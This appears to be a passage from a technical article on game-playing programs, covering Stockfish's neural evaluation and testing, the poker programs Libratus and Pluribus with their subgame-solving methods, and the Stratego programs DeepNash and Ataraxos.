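Futility pruning skips unpromising quiet moves near the search's depth limit. Suppose two plies remain, White is already sure of +1.0 from another move, and the network scores the current position at −2.5 for White. A quiet move seldom improves a position by more than some margin. If the margin for two plies is 2.0, White can reasonably hope for at most −0.5, so the program skips the quiet moves and tries only forcing ones such as captures and checks. The margin is larger when more plies remain, because the score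 has more time to change. The rule can miss a quiet move that sets up an unstoppable checkmate, although a search that starts a few plies nearer to the mate will find it.

Both rules depend on the evaluation. A formula that often misjudges positions by two pawns needs wide margins, which save little work. A more accurate network makes it safe to prune more, so part of the benefit of learning may come from deeper search. The Stockfish team's announcement of version 12 attributes its gain in strength to the network together with "associated tuning of the engine as a whole", without separating the two contributions.

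### Fishtest

Stockfish's developers play test games to decide such things as how many plies to take off after a null move and how wide a futility margin should be, because no theory gives the answers. Their testing system, Fishtest, runs on computers lent by volunteers and plays a changed version of the program against the current one. Gary Linscott, later a co-author of Stockfish, set up the framework in time for version 3, according to the Stockfish blog. By version 16, Fishtest could use tens of thousands of processor cores.

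Fishtest does not fix the number of games in advance. It compares two guesses about the change, for example that it costs half an Elo point or that it gains one and a half, and keeps a running total:

LLR = log [ probability of the results if the gain is +1.5 / probability of the results if the gain is −0.5 ].

A change passes if the log-likelihood ratio (LLR) reaches 2.94 and fails if it reaches −2.94. The limit 2.94 is the natural logarithm of 0.95/0.05, so each kind of error has a probability of about 5 percent when one of the two guesses is right. A change that passes in fast games usually gets a second test with more time for each move, since some ideas help only when the search has little time.

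In two changes from 2020, Stockfish's developers were working out when to use its new network and when to use its old formula. The forum post *Stockfish NNUE (Sergio 1817) vs Stockfish 060820 (Sergio 1817) (32 Thread Test)* reproduces the log of the first change, which used the network only when material was fairly even. Next Chess Move's *Use NNUE more for fortresses* records the second, which brought the network back when one side had more material but was making no progress. This can mean that the defender has a fortress, a setup that the stronger side can't break.

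| Change | Games | Wins | Draws | Losses | Gain in Elo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network only when material is fairly even, fast games | 3,168 | 560 | 2,208 | 400 | 17.6 |
| Network for possible fortresses, fast games | 51,824 | 5,836 | 40,335 | 5,653 | 1.2 |
| Network for possible fortresses, slower games | 29,768 | 1,747 | 26,431 | 1,590 | 1.8 |

The large improvement passed after about three thousand games, while the small one took more than eighty thousand over its two tests. Most of the small one's games were drawn, 78 percent at the fast speed and 89 percent at the slower one, and a draw between nearly equal players gives little information about which is stronger.

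By the standard approximation for tests of this kind, a change worth exactly nothing would pass both stages roughly once in 280 tries. It would pass the first stage about 19 percent of the time and the second, which compared gains of 0.25 and 1.75 points, about 2 percent of the time. Pruning rules and their margins go through the same procedure, so the rules in Stockfish are hand-written guesses that have passed tests over a great many games.

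Fishtest tests each change to Stockfish against a nearly identical previous version, so a change that helps there may help less against an opponent with different weaknesses.

### From shogi to Stockfish

The network came from computer shogi. Nasu (2018) described it in *EUNN*, a document submitted for that year's World Computer Shogi Championship. Most of the leading shogi programs then scored a position by adding up machine-learned weights for groups of three pieces that included a king. Because the score was a plain sum, it could not express that an arrangement of pieces helps in one situation and is wasted in another. Nasu wanted a neural network that could.

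Other programmers had tried large networks on GPUs, but apart from AlphaZero none had reported a program near the top level. Nasu kept the CPU and the minimax search and designed the network to suit them. It had 125,388 inputs for each king, because shogi has a larger board than chess and players can put captured pieces back into play. The later layers had the same sizes as in Stockfish's 2020 network. He chose these sizes so that the program could search about as many positions a second as with the old sums. The document contains no playing results, but programs with such networks were winning within a year. One of the first, YaneuraOu, won the 2019 world championship.

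Motohiro Isozaki, who wrote YaneuraOu, predicted in June 2019 that the same method would add around 100 points to Stockfish. Hisayori Noda, another shogi programmer, built a working version that year by adding the network to Stockfish 10, partly to give something back to the project whose search the shogi programs had borrowed. Chess programmers took little notice of it until summer 2020, when volunteers began training better networks.

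Stockfish's own search produced the training data for these first networks. A network learned to predict, from a position alone, the score Stockfish reached after searching to a moderate depth. This distillation gave the network the old formula's knowledge and whatever the search had added. The networks could then improve step by step, because a program with a better network produces better scores to learn from.

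Stockfish's developers merged the network into the main program on August 6, 2020. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE evaluation* reports two matches against the version with the hand-written formula. With one processor thread and ten seconds a game, plus a tenth of a second for each move, the network version won 24,193 games, drew 27,264 and lost 8,543, a gain of 92.8 Elo points. With eight threads and twice the time, it gained 89.5 points over 40,000 games. Both gains, which have an error of about two points either way, were very close to Isozaki's prediction.

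Both sides in these matches had the same time, so the gain already includes the cost of the slower evaluation. How large that cost was depended on the processor:

- cp4space gives a drop from about 100 million positions a second to 50 million.
- The chess server Lichess estimated that, on middle-aged processors, searching 2.25 million positions with the network took as long as 4 million with the formula. That is 56 percent of the old speed.
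- On a newer Intel server processor, with instructions suited to neural networks, the figure was roughly 78 percent, according to a developer's note on Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20200813-0539*.

Deep Blue's builders had worried about this trade-off between knowledge and speed. In Stockfish, the better evaluation won by a wide margin even at about half the speed, and Nasu's design kept the slowdown that small. The Leela approach of the time ran more than a thousand times slower than Stockfish, and no gain in accuracy would have made up for that inside the same search.

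### Dropping the hand-written formula

For three years Stockfish kept its old formula as a fast substitute for the network. The program used the formula in lopsided positions, where an exact score hardly matters, and saved time for the others. By August 2023 the formula was about 250 Elo points weaker than the network, according to a passage from Stockfish's wiki quoted in *SF wiki exploration*, and the developers deleted it. The gap had grown from about 90 points partly because the networks had improved, but also because the developers had been tuning the rest of the program to work with the network while the formula stayed the same. The 250 points therefore reflect more than the difference between learned and hand-written knowledge.

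Version 16.1, the first release without the handwritten evaluation formula, added a second, smaller network because Stockfish still needed a fast evaluation for easily decided positions. Version 19 removed that network because it had evaluated some positions badly.

| Version | Main change to the evaluation | Gain reported by the developers |
|---|---|---|
| 12 (2020) | Network on by default, formula kept for lopsided positions | At least ten times as many game pairs won as lost against version 11 |
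| 16 (2023) | Larger network, further use of Leela's data | Up to 50 Elo over version 15 |
| 16.1 (2024) | Formula removed, second small network added | Up to 27 Elo over version 16 |
| 18 (2026) | New inputs for threatened pieces | Up to 46 Elo over version 17 |
| 19 (2026) | New inputs for pairs of pawns, second network removed | Up to 44 Elo over version 18 |

A game pair is two games from the same opening, with each program playing each colour once. The gains in the table come from different tests, and each is the highest the developers saw, so adding them would overstate the total.

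People still choose what the network gets as input. By version 14 the developers had changed the list to 45,056 inputs for each side, which included the kings, and widened the first layer. The Stockfish team's notes on version 18 describe the threat inputs, which tell the network which pieces are under attack, as the result of a "massive community effort". Supplying this information directly helps a network that has only about a microsecond to run, much as Tesauro's hand-designed features helped TD-Gammon, although a large enough network could in principle work it out from the squares alone. The drawback is that a move now switches more inputs on and off, because it can open or block several lines of attack.

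Version 18 also uses search to correct the network during play, a technique called Correction History. Roughly, the program records how far the network's scores have differed from the results of deeper search in similar positions, and adjusts later scores accordingly. If the network keeps overrating positions with a certain pawn structure, the program lowers their scores for the rest of the game. The developers say this and other search changes made the program much better at recognizing stalemates and fortresses.

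The largest change is in the training data, which no longer comes mainly from Stockfish itself. The Stockfish team trained version 18 on more than 100 billion positions with evaluations from Leela, and version 19 on hundreds of billions of positions, all rescored by a strong Leela network. The small network thus learns to imitate a large one that is far too slow for Stockfish's search. Leela's network had itself learned from tree search, so every score that Stockfish computes without looking ahead depends indirectly on a great deal of earlier search. Training for version 19 also accounted for the rounding of weights to small whole numbers, so that the final network loses less accuracy.

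### Stockfish against its rivals

The Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC), an online competition, is the main public test of the two designs. Stockfish has won every main TCEC championship since late 2020. One season began on August 6, 2020, the day of the merge, and whether Stockfish would appear with the new network was a key question, according to *The 19th Top Chess Engine Championship, TCEC19*.

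Each season ends in a 100-game match between the two best programs. In Season 28 Stockfish beat Leela by 57.5 to 42.5, a lead of about 53 Elo points. In Season 29 it beat Reckless by 59 to 41, or about 63 points. Reckless also uses a small network inside an alpha-beta search, so the only evidence that final gives about tree search with a large network is that Leela did not reach it.

Leela has also won TCEC events in other formats, including Cup 11 and the sixth and seventh Swiss tournaments. A cup is a series of short knockout matches, in which a single lost game can decide a round. In a Swiss tournament each program plays a few games against many opponents, and the winner is often the one that beats weaker programs most reliably. A 100-game match is better evidence of which of two programs is stronger, but if half the games were drawn and the games were independent, chance alone could still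 move the estimated rating difference by 40 or 50 Elo points in either direction.

Hardware affects the margin as well. Alpha-beta programs run on processors with many cores and Leela runs on GPUs, so the organizers have to decide how much of each makes a fair match, and no choice is neutral. In Braun's experiments with a small program of Leela's type, each doubling beyond 10,000 searches a move added about 41 points. Leela searches far more than that in a championship and would probably gain less from a doubling, but a different choice of GPU could still shift the result by a good part of the Season 28 margin.

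TCEC's organizers also choose the openings. At this level, two programs that start from the normal position draw nearly every game, so a 100-game match would show almost nothing about which is stronger. The organizers therefore pick openings that favour one side, and each program plays both sides of the same opening. The pair of games ends level if the advantage is too small, because both games are drawn, or too large, because both programs win with the better side. Openings near the border between a draw and a win separate the programs best, because the stronger program can win with the better side and draw with the worse one.

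Stockfish's scale makes it easy to find positions on the border between a draw and a win. Since version 15.1, a score of 1.00 has meant a 50 percent chance of winning against an equal opponent, whereas in Shannon's formula 1 was the value of a pawn. Fishtest also uses a large collection of openings. The Stockfish team reports that the collection it adopted before version 16.1 was ten times the size of the previous one and came entirely from Lichess games. A score of 59 to 41 on selected openings therefore shows that Stockfish is stronger than Reckless, but the gap would be much narrower in ordinary games.

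The championship results also can't establish which search is better, because they compare complete programs on hardware that the organizers picked. In addition, Stockfish's recent networks learned from Leela's, so Leela's tree search and self-play contributed to Stockfish's wins.

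## Libratus and Pluribus: solving the rest of the hand during play

Poker programs can't search from the current position and ignore the rest of the game, as chess and Go programs can, because each player holds cards that the others don't see. For years, the strongest poker programs worked out a whole strategy in advance and mostly looked up their actions during play. Libratus, built by Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm at Carnegie Mellon University, recalculated its strategy for the later part of each hand while playing it. In January 2017 it became the first program to beat top specialists at heads-up (two-player) no-limit Texas hold'em.

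In hold'em, each player gets two private cards and bets in four rounds. Three shared cards appear before the second round, and one more appears before each of the last two. No-limit means a player may bet any amount up to all their chips. In the version researchers use, each player starts every hand with $20,000, and the larger of the two forced bets, the big blind, is $100.

### Information sets, equilibrium and exploitability

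An information set is a group of situations that a player cannot tell apart. Before any shared cards appear, a player knows only their own two cards, and the opponent could hold any of 1,225 two-card hands. All 1,225 situations belong to one information set, so the player has to act the same way in each. A strategy assigns a probability to every legal action at every information set.

The probabilities matter because a player who makes large bets only with strong hands reveals those hands, and opponents will call a player who always bluffs. Unlike the value of a chess move, the value of a bluff depends on how often the player makes it.

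A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can do better by changing only their own. In a two-player game where one player's gain is the other's loss, an equilibrium strategy cannot lose on average to any opponent, as long as the players take turns in both seats. In Imbue's *Noam Brown, FAIR* (2023), Brown says the poker work aimed for a strategy that opponents could not beat even if they knew it. Such a strategy wins less from weak players than one aimed at their mistakes.

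Exploitability measures how far a strategy falls short of this ideal, as how much more it loses to its best possible counter-strategy than an equilibrium strategy loses to its own. Poker researchers give it in thousandths of a big blind per hand (mbb). With blinds of $50 and $100, a player who folds every hand loses 750 mbb on average. Unlike an Elo rating, exploitability measures performance against the worst opponent a program could meet, so a program that beats every existing rival can still be highly exploitable.

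### The coin-toss game

Brown and Sandholm (2017), in *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games*, use a small game to explain why ordinary look-ahead fails when information is hidden. One player, the holder, sees how a fair coin landed, but the other, the guesser, does not. The holder can sell the coin, gaining 50 cents if it landed Heads and losing 50 cents if it landed Tails. Or the holder can play, in which case the guesser guesses Heads or Tails. The holder loses a dollar if the guess is correct and gains a dollar if it is wrong.

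Guessing Heads half the time loses an average of 25 cents a game, because the holder can sell every Heads for 50 cents and break even on average by playing every Tails. Always guessing Heads loses 75 cents a game. But a search that starts after the holder has chosen to play assumes a fair coin and equal stakes on both sides, so guessing Heads half the time looks reasonable.

The guesser's best strategy is to guess Heads 25 percent of the time and Tails 75 percent. A holder with Heads then earns 0.75 − 0.25 = 50 cents on average by playing, the same as by selling. A holder with Tails loses 50 cents on average either way. The holder averages zero over both sides, and the guesser can't do better, because the holder can average zero by selling every coin.

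Reversing the selling prices, so that Tails brings in 50 cents and Heads costs 50, changes the guesser's best strategy to guessing Heads 75 percent of the time, even though everything that can happen after the holder plays is the same. The best strategy therefore depends on the payoffs for selling, which a search that starts after the holder plays never reaches.

The game also shows why a program can't stop early and score the position the way a chess program does. When the coin shows Heads and the holder has played, the position is worth anything from −$1 to +$1 to the holder, depending on how often the guesser says Heads, so it has no fixed value for minimax to pass up the tree.

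### Counterfactual regret minimization

Poker programs find near-equilibrium strategies by playing against themselves. For each action at each information set, they keep a running total, called regret, of how much more that action would have earned than the strategy they were using.

Suppose a player can call, raise or fold, and the regrets so far are 3, 1 and −2. The usual rule, regret matching, ignores negative regrets and makes the probabilities proportional to the positive ones:

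- call: 3 / (3 + 1) = 0.75
- raise: 1 / (3 + 1) = 0.25
- fold: 0

In the next simulated hand, calling would lose 1 chip, raising would win 3 and folding would neither win nor lose any more. The current strategy therefore earns 0.75 × (−1) + 0.25 × 3 = 0 on average. The program updates each regret with

new regret(a) = old regret(a) + v(a) − Σ p(b) v(b),

where v(a) is what action a would have earned and the sum is the average just calculated. The regrets become 2, 4 and −2, so the next time the player will call a third of the time and raise two thirds. If no regret is positive, the program gives all actions the same probability.

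To get v(a) for every action, the program also follows actions it would not have chosen. It weights each result by the chance that the cards and the opponent's choices would lead there, leaving out the player's own probability of getting there. The method is called "counterfactual" because it values a decision as if the player had been trying to reach it.

The opponent learns in the same way. If one side raises too often with weak hands, the other learns to call more, and the regret for raising falls. The strategies can keep shifting, so the program uses the average strategy over all its simulated hands. In two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, this average approaches a Nash equilibrium.

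### Libratus's blueprint

Researchers used a version of this method to solve, almost exactly, two-player hold'em with fixed bet sizes, which has about 10^13 decision points. No-limit hold'em has about 10^161, too many for a computer to go through even once.

Brown and Sandholm therefore had Libratus solve an abstraction, a smaller game that keeps most of the strategic character of the real one. Their 2017 *Science* article describes two kinds of simplification. The first limits bets to a modest number of sizes, mostly round fractions or multiples of the pot. The second groups similar hands, so that a king-high flush might share a strategy with a queen-high flush. Libratus did no grouping in the first two betting rounds. In the third it put 55 million possible card combinations into 2.5 million groups, and in the fourth it put 2.4 billion into 1.25 million.

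Solving the abstraction produces the blueprint, a strategy for the whole game that is detailed early in a hand and coarse later. Computing it took about 3 million core hours on a supercomputer. The program mostly skipped actions with very negative regret, which made the calculation about three times as fast.

Unlike AlphaZero and Stockfish with NNUE, Libratus and its six-player successor, Pluribus, used no neural network. Their blueprints were tables of probabilities that the programs had calculated through simulated play. The programs learned in the sense that nobody wrote the strategy by hand or supplied records of human games.

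### Safe and unsafe solving

Subgame solving is the poker counterpart of search. When play reaches a later part of the hand, the program models what remains in more detail, with finer distinctions between hands, and solves that model during play. While a chess search produces one move, a subgame solution gives the probability of each action for every hand either player might hold, because how the program would play hands it doesn't have determines what the opponent can infer from its bets.

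The difficulty from the coin-toss game also arises here. Brown and Sandholm give the guesser a deliberately poor blueprint that guesses Heads half the time, guesses Tails a quarter of the time, and otherwise forfeits, which pays the holder a dollar. In the same blueprint, the holder plays three quarters of the time when the coin shows Heads and half the time when it shows Tails.

Unsafe subgame solving, the obvious way to try to improve on this, leaves the guesser worse off here than the blueprint did. It assumes that the holder follows the blueprint's strategy. Under that assumption, 60 percent of the coins in play show Heads, so the solution is to guess Heads every time. The holder can respond by playing only Tails.

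Safe subgame solving adds an imaginary choice before the subgame, where the opponent can either play on or take a fixed payment equal to what they could have earned in the subgame against the blueprint. In the coin-toss game, the payment is zero for Heads and 50 cents for Tails. A solution that gives the opponent no reason to refuse the payment cannot be worse than the blueprint. Guessing Heads anywhere from 50 to 75 percent of the time meets this test. One safe method picks 62.5 percent, which makes the smallest improvement as large as possible.

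| The guesser's strategy | What the best-playing holder earns on average |
|---|---|
| Blueprint | $0.50 |
| Unsafe solving: always Heads | $0.75 |
| Safe solving: Heads 62.5 percent | $0.375 |
| Equilibrium: Heads 25 percent | $0 |

Safe solving helps but stops well short of the equilibrium because its payments ignore the option to sell. A holder who plays with Heads has given up a guaranteed 50 cents. The guesser can therefore let that holder earn up to 50 cents in the subgame without giving anyone a reason to play Heads instead of selling it. Once the method counts the forgone 50 cents as a gift and raises the payment for Heads accordingly, the range of permitted strategies widens to include the equilibrium, which is guessing Heads 25 percent of the time.

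Libratus can concentrate on the hands an opponent is more likely to hold, rather than hands the opponent should already have folded. For example, a two and a seven of different suits is the worst starting hand in the two-player game. If subgame solving slightly raises its value in the later betting rounds, no sensible opponent will start playing it for that reason.

### How Libratus played a hand

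In the first two rounds, Libratus normally followed its blueprint and rounded an unusual bet to the nearest size in the blueprint. From the third round on, it used the blueprint only to estimate what each hand was worth to the opponent, much as a chess program uses an evaluation function where its search stops. It then solved the rest of the hand without grouping any cards together.

Libratus repeated the calculation each time the opponent bet, a method called nested subgame solving. If an opponent bet $150 and the nearest sizes in the abstraction were $100 and $200, the best response might differ a good deal from the response to either. Libratus therefore added the actual bet to the tree and solved what followed. It also changed its own bet sizes by up to 8 percent from hand to hand, which forced its opponents to keep adapting.

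Brown and Sandholm prove that if the estimated values of the opponent's hands are off by at most Δ, the resulting strategy's exploitability is at most 2Δ above the lowest that any change within the subgames could achieve. Libratus did not fully have this guarantee, because it used the unsafe method when it first reached the third round. The safe method would have needed about fifty times as much storage for the blueprint. Libratus used safe solving for every later bet. Tests on medium-sized games suggested that the unsafe first step usually did little harm, but nobody could measure Libratus's exploitability in the full game.

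A third component of Libratus filled gaps in the blueprint during the match. Each night it selected three opening-round bet sizes, based on how often the human players had used them and how far they were from sizes the blueprint already covered, and computed proper responses to them. The humans' bets determined which gaps were filled, but the new responses worked against any opponent.

### Two matches against professionals

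Carnegie Mellon's program Claudico had already challenged professionals in 2015. It played 80,000 hands against four leading players and lost by 9.1 big blinds per 100 hands, or 91 mbb a hand, according to Brown's lecture slides *RL for LLMs* (2026). In a TED talk captioned by VoiceTube, Brown recalls that Claudico had trained on almost a trillion hands over about three months, while its opponents had played perhaps 10 million hands in their lives. He says it took about 10 milliseconds to make a decision, while they sometimes thought for minutes.

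Libratus played four specialists, Jason Les, Dong Kim, Daniel McCauley and Jimmy Chou, over 20 days. It beat each of them individually and won by 147 mbb a hand over 120,000 hands, or about $1.76 million in chips. To reduce the effect of luck, the organizers dealt mirrored hands: the cards one human received against Libratus went to Libratus at another table. Brown and Sandholm reported a statistical significance of 99.98 percent, treating the hands as independent, though both sides adapted during the match.

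Several conditions favoured the humans. They set the schedule, discussed the program's weaknesses among themselves and used software each evening to analyse the day's hands. They could take as long as they liked, and averaged between 16 and 22 seconds a hand, compared with 13 for Libratus.

Each game ran on 14 processor cores on each of 50 nodes of the supercomputer. Solving subgames during the match took about 1.5 million core hours, and the nightly repairs took about the same. The whole project used about 12 million core hours, including early experiments.

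The change from a loss of 91 mbb to a win of 147 does not measure how much solving during play added, because Libratus also had a new blueprint and nightly repairs, and the two matches were played under partly different conditions. Neither result shows how the program would have done with one component removed.

### What solving added

A cleaner comparison comes from Libratus's games against Baby Tartanian8, the Carnegie Mellon program that had won the main computer poker competition in 2016.

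| Version of Libratus | Result against Baby Tartanian8, mbb a hand |
|---|---|
| Blueprint only | −8 ± 15 |
| Blueprint with unlikely actions removed in the last two rounds | 18 ± 21 |
| Nested solving, using only Baby Tartanian8's bet sizes | 59 ± 28 |
| Nested solving as in the match against humans | 63 ± 28 |

Without solving, Libratus was about as strong as Baby Tartanian8. With it, Libratus won by 63 mbb a hand. Baby Tartanian8 had beaten the next two programs in the competition by 12 and 24 mbb a hand. Solving gained about 71 mbb over the bare blueprint, but removing unlikely actions accounts for about 26 of that, so 45 is a fairer estimate of what solving added to the best version without it. The error ranges are wide enough that the true gain could be much smaller or larger.

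Brown and Sandholm could calculate exact exploitability in smaller games, flop hold'em, which has the first two betting rounds, and turn hold'em, which has the first three. In each game, they solved a blueprint with cards sorted into groups, then solved subgames without grouping.

| Game and number of card groups | Blueprint alone | With unsafe solving | With safe solving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small flop hold'em, 200 | 88.7 | 14.7 | 10.2 |
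| Small flop hold'em, 30,000 | 9.1 | 0.6 | 2.3 |
| Large flop hold'em, 200 | 283.7 | 65.6 | 49.3 |
| Large flop hold'em, 30,000 | 41.4 | 396.8 | 9.8 |
| Turn hold'em, 200 | 684.6 | 130.4 | 116.8 |
| Turn hold'em, 20,000 | 345.5 | 79.3 | 72.6 |

All figures are in mbb per hand. The *Science* article gives figures ten times as high for small flop hold'em with 30,000 groups, apparently because of a misplaced decimal point. The version of safe solving that estimates the opponent's payoffs and counts gifts cut exploitability by a factor of four to nine in every case. Unsafe solving often did nearly as well and once did better, but in one game it made the strategy almost ten times as exploitable as the blueprint.

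Brown and Sandholm also tested how much it helps to respond to the exact size of a bet. They removed one of three bet sizes from a program's abstraction and let the opponent use it. Rounding the bet to a known size, the best earlier technique, left the program exploitable for 1,465 mbb a hand. Nested solving reduced this to 119.

### The 100,000-fold claim

In the TED talk, Brown says experiments after Claudico's defeat showed that letting the program think for 20 seconds in a hand improved it as much as making the model 100,000 times larger and training it 100,000 times longer. His 2026 slides cite the 2017 paper on safe and nested solving for a similar comparison in "a medium-sized poker game".

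The paper's results allow a check, at least for the number of card groups, because they show how quickly a blueprint improves as groups are added. In small flop hold'em, a blueprint of 200 groups with solving reached 10.2 mbb, and one of 30,000 groups without solving reached 9.1. In large flop hold'em, the figures were 49.3 and 41.4. Interpolation between the tested sizes shows that in both games solving helped as much as multiplying the number of groups by a little over 100.

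The factor is far larger in turn hold'em. Increasing the blueprint from 200 groups to 20,000 only halved its exploitability, from 684.6 to 345.5, which was still about three times that of the 200-group blueprint with solving. If that trend continued, a blueprint without solving would need about 150,000 times as many groups to match the 200-group blueprint with solving, which agrees with Brown's figure.

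That estimate extends the trend far beyond the largest blueprint tested. It would also require about 30 million groups, more than half of the 55 million distinct situations that the paper counts for that round. A blueprint with one group per situation would have no grouping error, so the improvement must speed up before that point, and the true factor could be much smaller.

The 2017 results therefore support a factor of about 100 in two games, and a factor on the order of 100,000 only in the third, by extrapolation. They also measure exploitability, while Brown's claim is about performance in general. The results do show that in all three games, a little calculation during play helped at least as much as making the blueprint 100 times finer. The blueprint still mattered, because in every game starting from a better one also gave a better result after solving.

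### Pluribus and the depth limit

Libratus started solving the rest of a hand late in play, when it could calculate to the end. To search earlier, a program has to stop partway and estimate what follows, and the coin-toss game shows that a single score for each stopping point is not enough.

A program playing rock-paper-scissors might look ahead only to its own choice and assume that the opponent will then play each option a third of the time. Rock, paper and scissors would all have an expected value of zero, so the search would have no reason to prefer a mixture and could play rock every time. Those values are correct against an opponent at equilibrium, but they don't account for the opponent's ability to change strategy.

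In *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown, Sandholm and Amos, 2018), the search stops before the end of the game, and the opponent then chooses among several strategies for the rest of it. In rock-paper-scissors, the opponent might choose between always rock, always paper and always scissors. Playing rock every time would lose to always paper, and only an equal mixture is safe against all three. In poker, the choices might be the blueprint and versions of it that fold, call or raise more often.

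Brown and colleagues used the method to build a two-player program that beat two leading earlier programs while running on a four-core processor with 16 gigabytes of memory. They estimated that a program of this strength would previously have needed a supercomputer. *Limited Lookahead in Imperfect-Information Games* (2019) explains that the method provably leads to a Nash equilibrium in two-player games of this kind once there are enough continuations to choose from. In practice, a few are enough for strong play, and the method also works with more players.

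Pluribus used this kind of search in six-player no-limit hold'em, where the theory is much weaker. With several opponents, an equilibrium strategy no longer guarantees that a player won't lose, because the way the others play against each other can hurt that player. Brown and Sandholm had chosen the two-player game for Libratus partly to exclude collusion and to keep one bad player from deciding who wins.

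Brown reports in slides on his thesis that Pluribus played 10,000 hands over 12 days in June 2019 against a pool of 15 leading professionals, with one copy of the program and five humans at each table. Pluribus won with a statistical significance above 95 percent. The experiment used far fewer hands than the Libratus match, so it relied on techniques that subtract part of the luck from each result. The evidence for Pluribus's win is therefore weaker than the evidence for Libratus's, though Pluribus played a harder game.

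Computing Pluribus's blueprint cost less than $150, compared with about $100,000 for Libratus's, and Pluribus played on 28 processor cores without any graphics chips. The saving came from better algorithms for computing the blueprint as well as from depth-limited search.

### DeepStack, ReBeL and Student of Games

DeepStack, which a different group developed at the same time as Libratus, also solved subgames repeatedly during play, but it used a neural network to estimate values where its search stopped. The network took as input the probability of each hand that either player might hold, and it output the value of each hand. It needed these probabilities because a poker position has no fixed value without them. In the coin-toss game, the position after the holder plays has a fixed value only once we specify how likely the coin is to show Heads given that the holder played, such as 60 percent,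 and assume that both sides play well from there.

With this network, DeepStack could calculate a response to any bet from the first round on, whereas Libratus normally relied on its blueprint in the first round. DeepStack beat professionals in an online experiment. Brown and Sandholm object that these players did not specialize in the two-player game and that nobody had shown that DeepStack could beat earlier leading programs. Although Brown and Sandholm were DeepStack's rivals, their objection is specific and fair.

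Even with a network that estimates equilibrium values, search can make a program's strategy more exploitable. *Continual Depth-limited Responses for Computing Counter-strategies in Sequential Games* (2021) describes how depth-limited search programs limit this increase by adding artificial choices to the subgame, similar to Libratus's alternative payoffs.

DeepStack's builders trained its network on randomly generated poker situations that they had solved. ReBeL, which Brown helped to develop at Facebook's AI laboratory in 2020, came closer to AlphaZero's method by training its networks on its own games, with search choosing the actions and supplying the values to learn from. Student of Games, from DeepMind, applied a similar combination of self-play, learned values and search to chess, Go, poker and the board game Scotland Yard. These programs used learning in place of the blueprint but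 still searched during play.

All of these methods track every hand a player might hold. Brown points out in Latent Space's *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations* that this is manageable in hold'em because two cards can form only 1,326 pairs. Omaha poker, with four private cards, has 270,725 combinations. In Stratego, each player hides the identities of 40 pieces, which have far too many possible arrangements for a program to list.

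## Stratego and other hidden-information games: search dropped and brought back

In Stratego, two players each set up 40 pieces on a ten-by-ten board with their ranks hidden from the opponent, then take turns moving one piece. When a piece moves onto an enemy piece, both players reveal their ranks and the weaker piece leaves the board. A player wins by capturing the opponent's Flag. DeepMind's DeepNash reached a high level in 2022 with almost no search. Three years later, researchers at four American universities added search to a better-trained network and beat the game's most decorated human player.

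### Why the poker method did not fit

Hold'em programs can track all 1,326 hands a player might have, but one Stratego player can arrange the 40 pieces in about 1.4 × 10^33 ways. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues, 2022) gives 10^66, which is about the number of combined arrangements for both players. No program can store a table of either size, let alone update it after every move.

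Stratego's length is another obstacle. Libratus could calculate to the end of a poker hand, but a Stratego game often lasts hundreds of moves and has no natural breaks, like poker's betting rounds, where a program could divide it into smaller problems. Perolat and colleagues estimate that its game tree has 10^535 positions, compared with 10^360 for Go. The regret tables behind poker programs had been used for games with up to about 10^14 information sets.

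### DeepNash: training toward equilibrium

DeepNash learned by self-play alone, which is hard in a hidden-information game because two learners can keep changing strategies in response to each other without settling. In matching pennies, each player shows heads or tails. The matcher wins if the coins agree, and the opponent wins if they differ. If the matcher favours heads, the opponent learns to show tails, so the matcher switches to tails, the opponent switches to heads, and the cycle repeats. Poker programs avoid this by averaging their past strategies, but with a neural network that average takes a lot of memory or is inaccurate.

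Perolat and colleagues instead changed the reward, using an algorithm they call Regularized Nash Dynamics. When a player chooses action a and the opponent chooses b, the player's reward becomes

r(a, b) − η log [π(a) / π_ref(a)] + η log [π′(b) / π′_ref(b)].

π(a) is the probability that the player gives action a, and π_ref(a) is its probability under a fixed reference strategy. π′ and π′_ref are the same quantities for the opponent, and η sets the strength of the penalty. The change makes it costly to drift far from the reference, so learning settles down instead of circling. The strategies it settles on are not an equilibrium of the real game, so the algorithm makes them the new reference and starts again.

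Perolat and colleagues demonstrate this on matching pennies, with η = 0.2 and a reference in which both players nearly always show heads. They report the result of the first round, and the same equations give the results of the next two.

| | Matcher shows heads | Opponent shows heads |
|---|---|---|
| Starting reference | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| After round 1 | 89.6% | 26.3% |
| After round 2 | 47% | 39% |
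| After round 3 | 48% | 50% |

Both players approach the equilibrium of 50 percent. DeepNash applied the same loop to a deep network that sets up and moves the pieces.

The trained network still gave blunders small probabilities, which add up over a long game. A one-in-a-thousand chance of a losing move on each turn becomes a 39 percent chance over 500 turns. During play, DeepNash discarded most moves with a probability below 3 percent. Another filter caught obvious mistakes by looking ahead to DeepNash's move and the opponent's reply. It assumed that any hidden piece involved was the one that suited DeepNash best, and that the opponent chose the most damaging of the replies that were safe in every case. If even this optimistic estimate was more than 0.05 below the value of the current position, on a scale from −1 to 1, DeepNash dropped the move.

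This filter is a small search, but it changed DeepNash's move on fewer than 1.5 percent of turns against people and did not significantly raise its win rate against a copy without the filter. DeepNash's strength therefore came almost entirely from training.

In April 2022 DeepNash won 42 of 50 ranked games on Gravon, an online games site, and ranked third on the site both for 2022 and for all time. It also won at least 97 percent of its games against each of eight earlier Stratego programs. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, argue that the Gravon result overstates DeepNash's strength. Most strong players had left the site, and the opponents did not know that they were facing a program with a fixed strategy. At the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 demonstration games and lost 9, losing to most of the highest-ranked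 players who tried it. Sokota and colleagues have an interest in the comparison because they built a rival program, but the championship record supports their argument.

### Ataraxos: search as one more training step

That rival, Ataraxos, also learned by regularized self-play, but it adds a penalty to the training loss and leaves the reward unchanged. For the move network, the penalty grows as the network drifts away from a random mover, which picks a movable piece at random and then a random legal move for it. The penalty and the size of each network update both start large and shrink during training. When the penalty shrank too quickly, the program improved fast at first but then randomized too little and became easy to exploit, and when it shrank too slowly, the program stayed weak. Ataraxos also learned from at most a quarter of the moves, those whose estimated results differed most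 from what the network expected. This cut the time for each round of training by a factor of about 2.5 and improved play.

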